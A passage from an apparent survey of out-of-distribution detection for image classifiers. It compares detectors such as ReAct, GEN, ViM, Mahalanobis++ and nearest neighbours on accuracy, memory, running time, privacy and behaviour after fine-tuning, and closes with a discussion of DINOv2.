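The cap computed from the training set beat the cap computed from the input in 11 of the 12 comparisons. A percentile of the input's own features can't reveal when all of them are too large. If every feature is 5, ReAct* sets the cap at 5 and changes nothing, while a cap of 1 learned from training images would reduce them all to 1.

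RepVGG was the exception. On that network, the training-set cap made the energy score perform 11 points worse and GEN five points better. A statistic's effect can depend on the score it is used with, so having the right data doesn't guarantee a better detector.

Adding the training-set cap to GEN improved results by an average of 3.8 points for the three convolutional networks at the top of the table and 0.2 for the three transformers. Multiplying GEN by ViM's residual, which needs the main directions of the training features, also helped the convolutional networks more, adding 8.0 points compared with 1.6 for the transformers.

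This seems to contradict the other study, in which training statistics helped most on transformers. The results probably differ because the tests used different statistics. Mahalanobis++ removes variations in feature length that distort distances on many transformers, and neither ReAct nor the residual does that. The transformers in the ReAct test also started from higher GEN scores, which left less room to improve. The benefit of training data therefore varies between tests, even on ImageNet.

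### Trade-offs

The table combines these comparisons with the memory use and running times from earlier sections. Memory figures are for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Running times exclude the time taken by the network itself. They come from different experiments, so only large differences are meaningful.

| | Outputs only, such as GEN | Features or weights, such as SCALE and ClaFR | Summary statistics, such as Mahalanobis++ and ViM | Stored features, such as nearest neighbours |
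|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near OOD | Entropy was the best single choice across 47 ImageNet networks | CTM did poorly on ImageNet | Mahalanobis++ was best on vision transformers and ConvNeXt | NNGuide often did well on small images |
| Far OOD | GEN averaged 90% AUROC on six networks | Excellent on standard ResNet-50s, often weaker on transformers | ViM averaged 93% on the same six networks | Depends heavily on how the network learned |
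| Stability across recipes | Good for GEN, poor for the highest logit | SCALE ranks first on average but varies a lot | Good for GRAM, fDBD and relative Mahalanobis | Good |
| Access needed | Probabilities or logits | The weights | The weights and the statistics | The weights and ID images or their features |
| Memory | None | None for SCALE, up to 8 MB for ClaFR | 8 to 25 MB | 10 GB, or 100 MB for a 1% sample |
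| Running time per image | Negligible | About 0.01 ms for ClaFR | About 0.1 ms for ViM, over 100 ms for one Mahalanobis program | About 8 ms |
| Privacy | Reveals nothing beyond the outputs | Reveals nothing beyond the model | Some risk, smaller for pooled statistics | Can reveal whether an image was in the training set |
| After fine-tuning | Set a new threshold | Recompute from the new weights, set a new threshold | Recompute from ID data | Recompute every stored feature |

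Data-free detectors have their clearest advantage in the last row. A company that updates its classifier every week can apply GEN to each new version immediately, although it still needs some normal inputs to set the threshold. With nearest neighbours, it would first have to run its reference images through each new version. This takes only minutes for a 1% sample of ImageNet, but the company must have the right to keep those images.

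### Why ImageNet results transfer only partly

In nearly all these tests, the training images, the classes and the ID test images come from the same public collection, so the training statistics describe exactly what the evaluator counts as normal. When the training set is private, outsiders can't run the detectors that need those statistics, so they can't measure how much detection performance they lose without them. The gaps found on ImageNet are only a rough guide to that loss.

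The training recipe may also be private. A user who downloads a classifier with 81% accuracy can't tell from that number whether it resembles the original ResNet-50, on which ReAct accepts 17% of iNaturalist images, or the TorchVision 2 network, on which ReAct accepts 89%. A detector that has done well on public networks may therefore do badly on this one.

Large general-purpose models differ even more from the networks in these studies. DINOv2, an image model from Meta, was trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. It produces features but has no list of classes, so GEN, energy and ClaFR can't be used on it. In *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) applied nearest neighbours to its features, with ImageNet as the ID data. FPR95 averaged 29.3% across iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. An ordinary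 ResNet-50 with the same kind of detector had averaged 54.7% on the same four collections.

For this test, the researchers chose a collection of reference images to represent normal inputs, as any user could, instead of using DINOv2's full training set. DINOv2 also reached an FPR95 of 8.9% on two harder sets, ImageNet-O and NINCO, although its pretraining may have included similar images. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet, detection got worse on three of the four usual OOD sets. For a model like this, good features and a suitable reference set can matter more than access to the original training data.

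A user could find out which detectors work better on a particular model by testing several on it. The test requires a few hundred normal inputs and a varied set of abnormal ones. But a user who has those normal inputs can also build a small reference set from them, and so often has less need for a data-free detector.
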